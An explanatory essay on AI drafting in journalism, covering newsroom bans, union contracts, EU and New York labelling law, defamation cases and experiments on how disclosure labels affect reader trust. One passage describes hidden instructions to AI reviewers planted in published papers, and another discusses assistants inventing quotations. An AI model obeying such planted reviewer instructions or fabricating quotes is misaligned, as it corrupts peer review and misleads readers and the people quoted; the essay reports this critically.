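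Schnell said that the essay came from his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also cited evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him. That is a legitimate concern about detectors in general, but he had used ChatGPT, so the dispute is over how much of the wording it supplied. A Post spokesperson referred Semafor to the declaration.

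The word "manipulated" makes this declaration hard to apply. Read strictly, it covers text in which ChatGPT moved a single comma. A contributor who assumes the Post can't mean that may confirm the statement in good faith after using AI much more heavily. The question "Did an AI system write or reword any sentences in this article?" would be harder to misunderstand. Even Tofel, who doesn't think readers need to know about AI help with most op-eds, says in a passage Kennedy quotes that editors have "a responsibility for knowing who or what has done the writing".

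The Austin Chronicle requires new contributors to agree to its AI policy, but its public forms for letters and opinion columns only discourage generative AI. The weaker rule is probably realistic, since a weekly newspaper can't investigate every letter, but it means that a reader's op-ed may use AI in ways the paper's own staff can't.

Declarations don't stop impostors, and whoever posed as Caroline Williams would presumably have signed one. Publications need to check a new freelancer's identity separately, ideally with a call before commissioning the article. The mismatched invoices that exposed Margaux Blanchard and the Mississippi Free Press's columnist arrived after the work was done. Tobitt notes that commissioning editors have caught some other fake journalists before publication.

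### Union contracts

Journalists' unions want AI rules in their contracts partly because a publisher can usually rewrite its own AI policy at any time. At the Miami Herald, the protections allow AI for tasks including transcription, spell-checking, data analysis and summarising. "It's not necessarily terrible," one interviewee told CJR about the AI policy, "but they can change it anytime they like." McClatchy, the Herald's owner, sets policies for the whole company, but the unions at its papers can't bargain with it together.

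A contract also lets an outsider decide whether the publisher has broken the rules. Politico's contract with its union required 60 days' notice of AI tools that would substantially affect members' jobs, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had violated the contract with its AI-written live summaries of political events and with a tool that generated policy reports for subscribers. In this case management had broken the rules, whereas Crikey, Berlingske and Ars Technica were judging the conduct of individual writers.

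In March 2026 the union at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, authorised what Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) called the first strike over AI protections at an American newsroom. Union contracts mainly protect jobs and working conditions, so they don't necessarily require newsrooms to label AI-drafted stories for readers. They also rarely help freelancers such as Tarnawsky, who are usually outside the bargaining unit.

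### How academic journals differ

Newsrooms with AI policies chose bans, but most of the academic journals in He and Bu's study required disclosure, and very few banned AI. Journals generally refuse to list an AI tool as an author because an author has to be able to take responsibility for the work.

The difference makes some sense, because readers of a scientific paper care mainly about its methods and results, and many scientists write in a second language, while a newspaper sells the writing as well as the facts. But hardly any authors disclose AI use, so journals end up acting on the same visible faults as newspapers do. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a high school student's paper on AI in the pharmaceutical industry because it cited references that don't exist.

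The title of that article comes from instructions to AI reviewers that have turned up in published papers. Peer review is supposed to be the human check on a manuscript, but whoever wrote those instructions expected some reviewers to hand the job to an AI assistant. The instructions also got past everyone who prepared the papers for publication.

### A total ban or human review

Supporters of a total ban can point out that it is easy to state and avoids arguments about how much AI help is acceptable. Crikey could remove Tarnawsky's articles without establishing how much of them ChatGPT had written. A ban also stops a writer from starting with one corrected sentence and gradually moving on to a rewritten page.

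A ban on AI is less clear in practice than it sounds. The Austin Chronicle observes that people who want to opt out of AI are probably already using it through their smartphones. Spell-checkers and search engines now contain language models too, so almost any ban needs exceptions like USA Today's for spelling and grammar. Editors then still have to judge how much help is too much.

A ban is also hard to enforce evenly. An editor can't see a writer brainstorming with a chatbot, and a detector may miss light editing. Tarnawsky, Ellis and Schnell all described their AI use openly when asked. A contributor who denied everything might have kept their article online, so a strict ban can punish writers who admit to minor help while missing those who conceal AI drafting.

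A rule requiring human review avoids these problems because it applies to any use of AI. It also suits AP, which does many kinds of work and can't foresee every tool. But an editor can satisfy a rule that "a journalist must review all output" by glancing at the page. CNET, McClatchy and Abu-Fadel's publisher all had people review AI drafts, and errors got through in all three cases.

For most opinion pages, the best rule is probably to ban AI-written sentences but allow AI for proofreading and research. The Los Angeles Times and the Oregonian have roughly this rule, and contributors can follow it without having to interpret a word like "manipulated". It still won't catch people who lie, and editors must decide how it applies to translation and to writers with disabilities who depend on an AI assistant.

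A newsroom that drafts with AI needs a more exact review rule. The rule could require reviewers to open the source for every name, number and quotation, and to record that they did. The newsroom could also test the review by planting errors. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into baggage scans to test screeners and keep them alert, and an editor could similarly change a figure in one of every 20 drafts. If reviewers catch only six out of ten planted errors, the newsroom needs to change the process or draft less with AI. Before an article went online, the publishing system would have to remove any planted error the reviewer missed.

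## Legal duties to label AI-written text

Newspapers can mostly choose their own rules on AI drafting, but since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required publishers in the EU to label some AI-written text. The requirement exempts text that a person has reviewed, which probably includes most AI-drafted text in newspapers.

### What Article 50 requires

*Article 50*, on the European Commission's website, sets separate duties for companies that supply AI systems and those that use them. Providers, such as OpenAI or Google, must mark their systems' output, whether text, images, audio or video, in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as AI-generated. They don't have to mark output when the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied.

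A deployer, meaning anyone who uses an AI system professionally, must tell readers when text it publishes "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" was generated or altered by AI. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms with examples. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Under the guidelines, the deployer is the newspaper, not the reporter who typed the request. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic or cultural development that people might debate. The duty does not cover novels or a consultant's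 private advice to a client.

The guidelines count spelling correction and minor polishing as standard editing, but not summaries or any paraphrase that changes the style, structure and meaning. They are less clear about translation. They exempt AI translations from the provider's duty to mark AI output, yet they list a translated article as exempt from the publisher's duty to label it because somebody reviewed it. This implies that an unreviewed translation needs a visible label.

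### What is in force in December 2026

Both duties now apply in full. The EU postponed only part of the provider's duty, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law was published on July 24. Providers of systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to start marking their output, and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) noted the end of that grace period. Publishers got no extra time. They don't have to label articles published before August 2, but the duty covers an article drafted in July and published in September.

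A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The European Commission published the final version on June 10 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*) and later judged it adequate. According to the Commission, the code had 266 signatories by November 18, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. A few news publishers have signed the part about labelling, including 15min and Lrytas in Lithuania and several Greek titles.

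The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) normally requires providers to use both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which is required for any plain text longer than 200 tokens. Providers must also offer a way to detect the watermark, but because text watermarks are less reliable, they may restrict the detector to verified users such as news organisations, fact-checkers and researchers. An opinion editor could therefore check a suspicious submission, while an ordinary reader might not be able to check the published column. In either case, the check would fail if the text had been thoroughly paraphrased.

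The marking duty already affects text outside Europe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic has begun watermarking Claude's output worldwide. Some users complained that this would make the writing worse, but experts reject that claim, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

Under the code, publishers should put a clear label at the top of the text or near the headline. The code provides one icon for fully AI-generated text and another for text that AI modified. If AI wrote only part of an article, the publisher may label just that part.

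### A news story, an automated page and a press release

Suppose a reporter has an AI assistant draft a story about a council's decision to close three libraries and checks the draft against the minutes. If an editor with the power to reject the story then reads and approves it, the newspaper does not have to label it. The European Commission's guidelines require a real examination of the substance, including fact-checking, so a spelling check or a quick approval would not be enough. If someone then has an assistant make the approved story livelier, the exception no longer applies, and presumably a person has to review the new version.

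The exception requires a review, but the review doesn't have to catch every error. If CNET's account of its editing is right, its explainers would probably have qualified despite their errors.

A website that posts AI summaries of council meetings without a person reading them first must label them, even if a second AI system checks them. Readers must be able to see the label without doing anything, so CNET's original notice, which appeared only when a reader clicked on the byline, would not have met this requirement.

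A site like Quartz, where one person publishes a story roughly every nine minutes, is a harder case. The guidelines set no minimum time for a review. At that speed, the publisher might struggle to show that anyone had checked the facts, though a regulator might also struggle to disprove it.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a local publisher with an annual turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

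The guidelines' examples do not include press releases, but they do include similar texts. A listed company must label AI-altered investor reports on its website unless somebody has reviewed them. Advertisements and product descriptions are exempt unless they make claims about matters such as health or safety. A company could therefore publish an unreviewed AI press release about a new biscuit flavour without a label, but it would have to review or label one announcing a recall of the biscuits. Its own staff can do the review. A company that has signed the code also needs a policy naming whoever holds editorial responsibility.

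A newspaper that prints the release unchanged has no duty to label it, because it is only passing on text someone else produced, though the Commission encourages it to keep any existing marking. If a reporter has an AI assistant rewrite the release, the newspaper becomes a deployer and must review or label the result. The Sun-Times would likewise have had no duty to label its summer reading list. The duty would have fallen on King Features or its freelancer, if a list of novels counts as a matter of public interest.

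### For and against exempting reviewed text

At most newspapers, an editor reads articles before publication, so most of their AI-drafted text may not need a label in the EU. If European newspapers disclosed AI use as rarely as the American papers in the audit, that alone would not show they were breaking the law.

One argument for the exception is that a publisher already answers for everything it prints, however it was written. The exception also gives publishers a reason to check AI drafts, since checking spares them the label. If the law required a label on every article in which an assistant had reworded a paragraph, readers could not tell those articles by the label from pages that nobody had checked. Closer state supervision could also expose confidential sources.

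However, human review is a weak guarantee, as the Sacramento Bee's AI rewrite showed. Publishers who skip the review will also be hard to catch, because Bontcheva and colleagues let news organisations rely on their existing procedures and do not ask anyone to document the review of individual texts.

Knowing that a text was reviewed also doesn't help readers tell who wrote it. An editor can check every fact in an opinion column without knowing whether the named author wrote any of it. Under Article 50, columns like Hausmann's and Druckenmiller's would need no label if an editor had reviewed them properly.

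The exception is therefore easier to defend if the label is meant to warn readers that nobody checked the text than if it is meant to tell them who wrote it. The Commission wants Article 50 both to reduce misinformation and to help people recognise AI content, and the exception serves the first aim much better. The EU could make the exception more credible by requiring publishers to record who reviewed each AI-drafted article and when.

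### New York's bill

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act with support from both parties. The act would require news organisations to label content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*. The original version, set out on the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) page, also had sections on oversight of AI systems and workplace protections, but the legislature dropped them.

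TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* reports that the bill went to Governor Kathy Hochul. She does not appear to have acted on it by early December. In November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that the platforms' answers might be wrong. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she objected to that bill's "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and said it might be unconstitutional.

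The FAIR News Act is narrower than the bill she vetoed, but it would regulate the press directly. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised. A publisher could argue that a compulsory label is also forced speech, although a short factual notice interferes much less with editing than a full reply does.

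New York's exception is quite different from the EU's. A news organisation would not have to label content that is eligible for copyright registration, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026). American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the US Copyright Office does not consider writing a prompt enough. The exception would therefore depend on how much a person contributed creatively. An editor who checked every fact in an AI draft but changed no words would need a label in New York but not in the EU, while an editor who rewrote the draft creatively without checking it might need one only in the EU.

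The copyright test would also be hard to apply to mixed articles, which were common in the audit. A person can register the parts they wrote but not the AI-written parts, so it is unclear whether a half-AI-written article would be eligible.

### Laws in force in Asia

China has had broader rules since September 1, 2025. AI services must put hidden labels in the metadata of the files they generate, and visible labels on text that could mislead people about its origin. Online platforms must look for the hidden labels and tell readers when they find them. Anyone who posts AI-generated content online must declare it. A user can ask for text without a visible label, but the service must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep records for at least six months.

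The Chinese rules have no general exception for text that an editor has reviewed, so as written they cover much more newspaper drafting than Article 50 does. They also give a government that censors the press more ways to trace who produced a text, which would trouble reporters with confidential sources.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that supply generative AI to label its output. The duty does not cover a newspaper that merely uses an assistant to write articles.

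### False quotations and defamation

A publisher can be liable for AI-written text even where no law requires a label. The main risk is defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A false quotation can be defamatory if it makes the person quoted seem foolish, dishonest or cruel.

The leading American case on altered quotations is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over quotations in a profile by Janet Malcolm, including one in which he supposedly called himself an "intellectual gigolo". The Supreme Court ruled that deliberately changing a speaker's words is not knowing falsehood unless it materially changes the meaning. A jury later found for Malcolm. Under this rule, a person whose words an AI assistant had paraphrased faithfully would have little basis for a libel suit, even if the paraphrase was wrongly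 presented as a direct quotation.

Public figures in the United States must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. They probably could not prove this about a reporter who sincerely believed an AI assistant's supposed transcript, however careless the reporter had been. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence, and failing to open a link to the original speech could well be negligent. Either kind of claimant would have a stronger case against a writer who had already caught a tool inventing quotations and kept publishing its output unchecked.

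German law protects people's words more directly. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an interview that a magazine had invented. In 2023 the magazine *Die Aktuelle* printed an "interview" with the racing driver Michael Schumacher in which an AI system had produced the answers. The publisher paid his family €200,000, even though the article mentioned AI near the end.

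Publishers can't expect to avoid liability by blaming their software. In 2024 a regional court in Kiel held the operator of a business-information website responsible for a false report that a company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets, although the site's software had published the report without human involvement. The same year, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for the wrong advice it gave about fares.

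Someone defamed by an AI-written article may not succeed in suing the AI company instead of the publisher. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim, in response to a journalist, that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. A newspaper that had printed the claim could not have relied on those warnings, since its readers would not have seen them.

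### Undisclosed AI use as a breach of contract

Contracts matter most when the text is accurate and nobody's reputation has suffered. In freelance contracts, writers often promise that the work is original and that they own the rights they are selling. In the United States, AI drafting can break the second promise because the writer may have no copyright in the AI-written sentences. An explicit ban on AI makes the publisher's case simpler, provided the writer agreed to it. Crikey, for example, would have had trouble enforcing guidelines it had never sent to Tarnawsky.

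The arbitrator's ruling against Politico shows that a union can win a contract claim over AI, but the case concerned notice and human oversight, not a writer's concealment. Deloitte agreed to give the Australian government a partial refund, so no court decided whether its undisclosed use of AI had breached the contract. There seems to be no reported judgment in which a publisher recovered money from a writer only for concealing AI drafting.

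Damages would be a problem for such a claim. If the article was accurate and readers liked it, the publisher might have lost little beyond the difference between the fee it paid and what it would have paid for AI-assisted work. Italy partly avoids this problem in professions such as law and accountancy. Since October 2025, their members have had to tell clients which AI systems they use, even if the contract doesn't mention AI.

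## How readers respond to disclosure

Most people say they want to know when a professional uses AI, which is the premise of rules like Italy's. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults about AI in health care. Becker's reports in *Patients want a say over AI in their care* that 72% said it was extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them about it. For AI that analyses medical scans, the figure was 81%.

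News readers also want to be told when AI was used. But in experiments, they tend to trust a news organisation less when it labels its use of AI. An honest publisher may therefore lose trust that a more secretive competitor keeps.

### What readers say they want

Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults for Pew in June 2025. Of them, 76% said it was extremely or very important to know whether a picture, video or text was made by AI or a person, but only 12% were confident they could tell, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection*. In a 2024 survey by Trusting News, an American organisation that helps newsrooms earn trust, 94% of respondents wanted journalists to disclose AI use, according to WYSO's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026).

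It costs nothing to tell a pollster that you want more information, so these figures don't show how much readers care. Questions about comfort are more revealing. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025), in *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, asked about 12,000 people in six countries about four ways of making news:

| How the news is made | Comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
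| Mostly by a journalist, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a journalist | 62% |

Human oversight adds only 9 points to the figure for fully automated news, while putting a journalist in charge adds another 22. People may doubt that the oversight happens. Only 33% thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, including only 19% of those who strongly distrust the news.

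Comfort with AI also depends on the task. Among respondents, 55% were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar, 33% with AI writing the text of an article, and 19% with an artificial presenter or author.

In the same survey, 77% said they used news daily but only 19% said they saw AI labels daily, ranging from 6% in Britain to 33% in Japan. This is unsurprising when so few newspapers disclose AI use. Even so, only about 15% said they often or always suspected that a news organisation had used AI without saying so.

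### How much trust a label costs

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon had 1,483 Americans each read one of three news stories written by an AI system, about the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The stories carried the name of an invented publisher, "Intelligent Press". Some readers saw a label disclosing the use of AI, some saw a list of links to the story's source articles, and others saw both or neither.

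On a scale from 0 to 10, readers who saw no AI label rated the publisher's trustworthiness at 5.9 on average, and those who saw one rated it at 5.5. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small (about 0.17 standard deviations). If you picked one reader at random from each group, the one who saw the label would be the less trusting of the two only about 55% of the time.

The label lowered readers' opinion of the publisher but made no clear difference to how accurate or fair they thought the story was. The drop was largest among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work, while people who distrusted the news hardly reacted. This is awkward for newspapers, because their subscribers presumably come mostly from the first group.

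Readers may be right to become more cautious when a publisher discloses AI drafting. In the American newspaper audit, AI-labelled articles were much more likely than human-labelled ones to contain a hallucinated claim, and readers who don't know a publisher have little else to judge it by. Their caution is unfair mainly to publishers that check their AI drafts properly, especially when a competitor avoids it by hiding its own AI drafting.

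People outside journalism face a similar penalty. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025), reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants according to Verdict. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Calculated the same way, trust fell by about 7% in Toff and Simon's experiment, though percentages from different rating scales are only roughly comparable.

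Schilke and Reimann tried to explain the penalty in a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They analysed people's written reactions to AI use, then ran and repeated an experiment in which people responded to a described situation. In the experiment, disclosure lowered ratings of how normal the person's way of working was, how committed they were to the job, and how authentically theirs the result was. Schilke and Reimann also claim that each drop leads to the next and finally to lower trust, but this is less certain because it relies on a statistical model of the ratings.

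If this explanation is right, a label promising that the facts are correct will not satisfy everyone, because some readers object that the journalist didn't do the work.

### Real newsrooms

The readers in Toff and Simon's study saw one article from a fictional publisher. A regular reader of a real newspaper has years of experience with it, which might soften the effect of a label or make the disappointment worse.

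Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes research with Toff in which ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland put AI disclosures on real stories, each with a link to a survey. After reading the disclosure, 42% of respondents said they were less likely to trust the story and 30% said they were more likely to. Nearly half felt positive about the information in the disclosure and 32% felt negative, so some people apparently liked being told but still trusted the story less.

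These percentages are a poor guide to how ordinary readers respond. Everyone who answered had noticed the disclosure and cared enough to click on the link. About 80% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 30% thought news organisations should never use AI under any circumstances. People are also poor judges of what has changed their minds. In this survey, those who distrusted the news were more likely to say that the label had reduced their trust. But in Toff and Simon's experiment, distrustful people who had seen a label barely differed from those who had not. Survey respondents who already disliked the media may have been expressing that dislike rather than reporting an effect of the label.

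Trusting News and Toff also ran two experiments with Americans. The first had 3,995 participants and used an invented publisher. Labels saying that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents caused small but statistically significant drops in trust. The drop for AI drafting was not significant. The difference between these results may well be chance, since it would be strange if readers minded transcription more than drafting.

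The second experiment, with 2,008 people, used real stories from USA Today and Swissinfo under the outlets' own names. Disclosing an AI translation made almost no difference to trust, and the drop for an AI summary was not significant. This is encouraging for established publications, but the experiment also involved less contentious uses of AI and added links to the publishers' AI policies. Any of these changes could explain the milder reaction.

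None of these studies followed readers for months, so they can't show whether labels lead subscribers to cancel, or whether readers come to value a newspaper that is consistently honest about its methods. A newspaper could find out by giving groups of subscribers differently worded labels for a year, all disclosing the AI use, and comparing how many in each group cancel.

### Short labels, detailed labels and source lists

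The first Trusting News experiment compared labels with different amounts of information. The shortest said only that AI was used. Longer labels added, in turn, what it was used for, that a person had reviewed the result, and why the newsroom had used it. Readers' confidence in the publisher rose with each addition. But confidence was highest when there was no label or the label said that nobody had used AI.

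Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found nearly the opposite. They recruited 40 people around a research institute and excluded six who had not noticed or read a label, even though the instructions told them to. The remaining 34 read short political and lifestyle articles from invented outlets. Everyone first read unlabelled articles, and then one group saw one-line labels and the other saw detailed ones. Participants could also spend tokens to see an article's source, and said whether they would subscribe:

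| Measure | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles, from 3 to 15 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles, from 3 to 15 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source they checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line label barely reduced trust, while the detailed one reduced trust in lifestyle articles and seems to have put people off subscribing. But the percentages imply that only 18 people saw the detailed labels and 16 saw the one-line labels. When the detailed label said that AI had written most of the text, four of the 18 would have subscribed, so two or three different answers would have changed the result considerably.

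The detailed labels also listed more uses of AI. For lightly edited articles, the short label mentioned an extra layer of AI editing, while the long one listed structuring, language refinement and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to these additional uses rather than to the label's length. The Trusting News experiment is better evidence on this point because it was about a hundred times larger and added explanations to the same basic disclosure. It suggests that saying what AI did and who checked the result is somewhat better than saying only "AI was used", but that readers still lose some trust.

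A promise of human review is not enough to preserve trust. Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell when people learned that a human had reviewed the AI's output. This is unfortunate for newspapers, because human review is the easiest reassurance to offer and readers say they want it. In Trusting News' earlier research, 91.5% of people said it would be very important to know whether a person had been involved and had reviewed the content.

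Toff and Simon found that the AI label reduced trust in a story, but that adding a list of sources largely offset the loss. This is the most promising result for publishers, but it comes from one experiment. The stories were also based entirely on published articles, so the list could link to every source. A reporter whose story depends on interviews, some of them confidential, can't offer readers the same reassurance.

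Softer wording may help too. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes a study by Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider that compared text labelled as AI-"influenced", "assisted" or "generated". The 415 participants found the "influenced" version most credible and the "generated" version least. However, "influenced" could describe anything from brainstorming to a full draft, so a publisher that used it for a machine-written article would gain credibility by telling readers less. Admitting only to assistance also doesn't always avoid the penalty. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty for both AI-assisted text and text written entirely by AI.

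Some labels may cause less distrust because fewer people see them. In Trusting News' second experiment, more than 80% of people noticed labels in a sidebar or at the bottom of the article. Only 44% noticed labels that appeared when they moved the cursor over an icon, and only 26% did for translations. Trusting News suggests that a label readers have to click on may be a "happy medium". This seems a poor compromise, because most readers would remain uninformed and a hidden label would not be enough where EU law requires one.

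A better compromise would be a short visible label with a link to the details. In interviews, 22 of Prajod and colleagues' 34 participants preferred the detailed labels, and eight of the 11 who preferred one-line labels suggested a way to get more information on request. The experiment did not test how a short label with a link would affect trust.

### Whether silence pays

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell when people disclosed their use of AI, and fell further when somebody else revealed it. In an article published by the University of Arizona, they describe the decision whether to disclose as a choice between a likely backlash now and the risk of a worse one later.

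For a purely selfish publisher, the choice between disclosure and silence depends on the chance of getting caught. If disclosure reduces trust by d, exposure reduces it by e, and the probability of exposure is q, then the expected loss of trust from silence is q × e. Silence is the better choice when q is less than d/e. If exposure reduced trust three times as much as disclosure, for example, silence would be better when the chance of exposure was below one in three.

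The chance for a single article is usually far lower than that, but it adds up over many articles. If a newspaper published 500 unlabelled AI articles a year and each had a one in 1,000 chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure would be about 39%, and better detectors should raise it. One scandal could also make readers doubt everything else the newspaper has published, while labelling all 500 articles might have reduced their trust a little each time. Nobody has measured how long either kind of damage lasts, so we can't tell from the experiments which policy is better for a newspaper's reputation.

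Publishers can't count on being rewarded for disclosing AI use. The best reason to disclose it is that readers want to know and have no reliable way to find out for themselves. A disclosure rule that applied to every publisher would at least stop those that hide their AI use from gaining an advantage. It probably wouldn't remove the penalty for disclosing, because Schilke and Reimann found one whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

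The penalty might shrink as people get used to AI. In the Trusting News survey, more than 40% of those who used AI at least weekly said the disclosure made them more likely to trust the story. But Reimann told the University of Arizona that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. Younger respondents to the Trusting News survey also used AI more than older ones but reacted more negatively.

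### Labels and persuasion

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether labels make people more critical of machine-written arguments, as some supporters of labelling hope. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an "expert AI model" had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

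The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made a difference of only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could therefore have reduced the persuasive effect by up to about a fifth without the experiment detecting it, but probably not by much more. Nearly everyone in the AI-label group (94.6%) believed the label, so disbelief can't explain the result. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

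Toff and Simon found that a label lowered trust in the publisher but not the article's accuracy ratings. People seem to judge an article mostly on its content when they have the full text, but headlines give them less to judge. Prajod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi in which people rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true. Altay and Gilardi think people took the label to mean that no human had been involved.

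Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, which gave labels a better chance of showing an effect. But calling the model an expert may have made its arguments more convincing than a plain "written by AI" would have. The messages also had no named author, so the experiment can't show how a label would have affected the weight that Druckenmiller's reputation as an investor gave his article.

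Labels can also make readers worse at judging what is true. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports an experiment in which AI labels lowered trust in true posts about science and raised it in false ones, even among readers interested in the topic. The posts imitated those on a Chinese platform but showed no likes or reposts, and attitudes to AI may differ elsewhere.

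## What an assistant should do when someone else will sign its text

An AI assistant has usually finished drafting an article before the publisher decides whether to label it. The user knows the assistant wrote the draft, so the assistant has not deceived the user. But readers never see the conversation, and the article may mislead them about the facts, what a quoted person said, or who wrote it.

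An assistant that invents a fact or a quotation is the source of the falsehood. But it doesn't choose the byline, and it can't tell whether the user will add a label, rewrite every sentence or throw the draft away. It should be much stricter about facts and quotations than about authorship. It also controls the notes that go with the draft, which are its only way to warn the user about problems that may come up later.

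The people quoted in an article have the least protection. Users can question the assistant and readers can distrust the article, but someone quoted in it, such as a mayor, may learn of an invented quotation only after it is published.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version dates from October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it is organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms. Accurate quotation is a professional norm in journalism, so care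 should protect a mayor who has no part in the conversation, but a value this general leaves a lot to the model's judgment.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

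In the version dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Users and developers can override a "user-level" rule only with an explicit instruction, while context alone can override a "guideline".

| Subject | What the model should do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", whether by false statements or by withholding important information | User |
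| Uncertainty | Express it whenever it should affect what the user does | Guideline |
| Factual errors | Look things up, hedge or decline to answer; leave out doubtful details that aren't essential | User |
| Overstepping | When editing or translating a text, change only what the user asked to change | User |

The third parties in OpenAI's rule on lying presumably include readers, but the rule does not discuss text that a user will publish under their own name. One of its examples also judges honesty by what the user expects. A user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical news article, and the model supplies them. OpenAI explains that "it's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth".

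The model is right to help with the satire, but this explanation would also allow it to invent a quotation for a real news story, since a reporter who asks for one doesn't expect it to be true either. A better test is what the eventual reader will believe, because news readers, unlike satire readers, don't expect invention.

Explicit instructions also override the rule. "Add a quote from the mayor" implies that a quote exists, so it isn't an instruction to lie. "Make up a quote from the mayor" is explicit, and a user who wrote it could argue that they had overridden the rule. The Spec has rules that no user can override, including ones against breaking the law, but inventing a bland quotation may not be illegal.

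OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for explicit rules on the grounds that a model usually lacks information about the user's full situation, what the user will do with the output, and what safeguards exist elsewhere. That fairly describes an assistant drafting a news story. The same article describes the Spec as a target for model behavior that models don't yet fully meet.

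The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has honesty rules that cover the model's own sincere assertions, but not persuasive writing or role-play that a user has requested. It separately lists not deceiving third parties on a user's behalf among the standards of a good professional. That standard addresses readers more directly than OpenAI's satire example does, but it doesn't settle whether a byline that doesn't disclose AI drafting deceives them.

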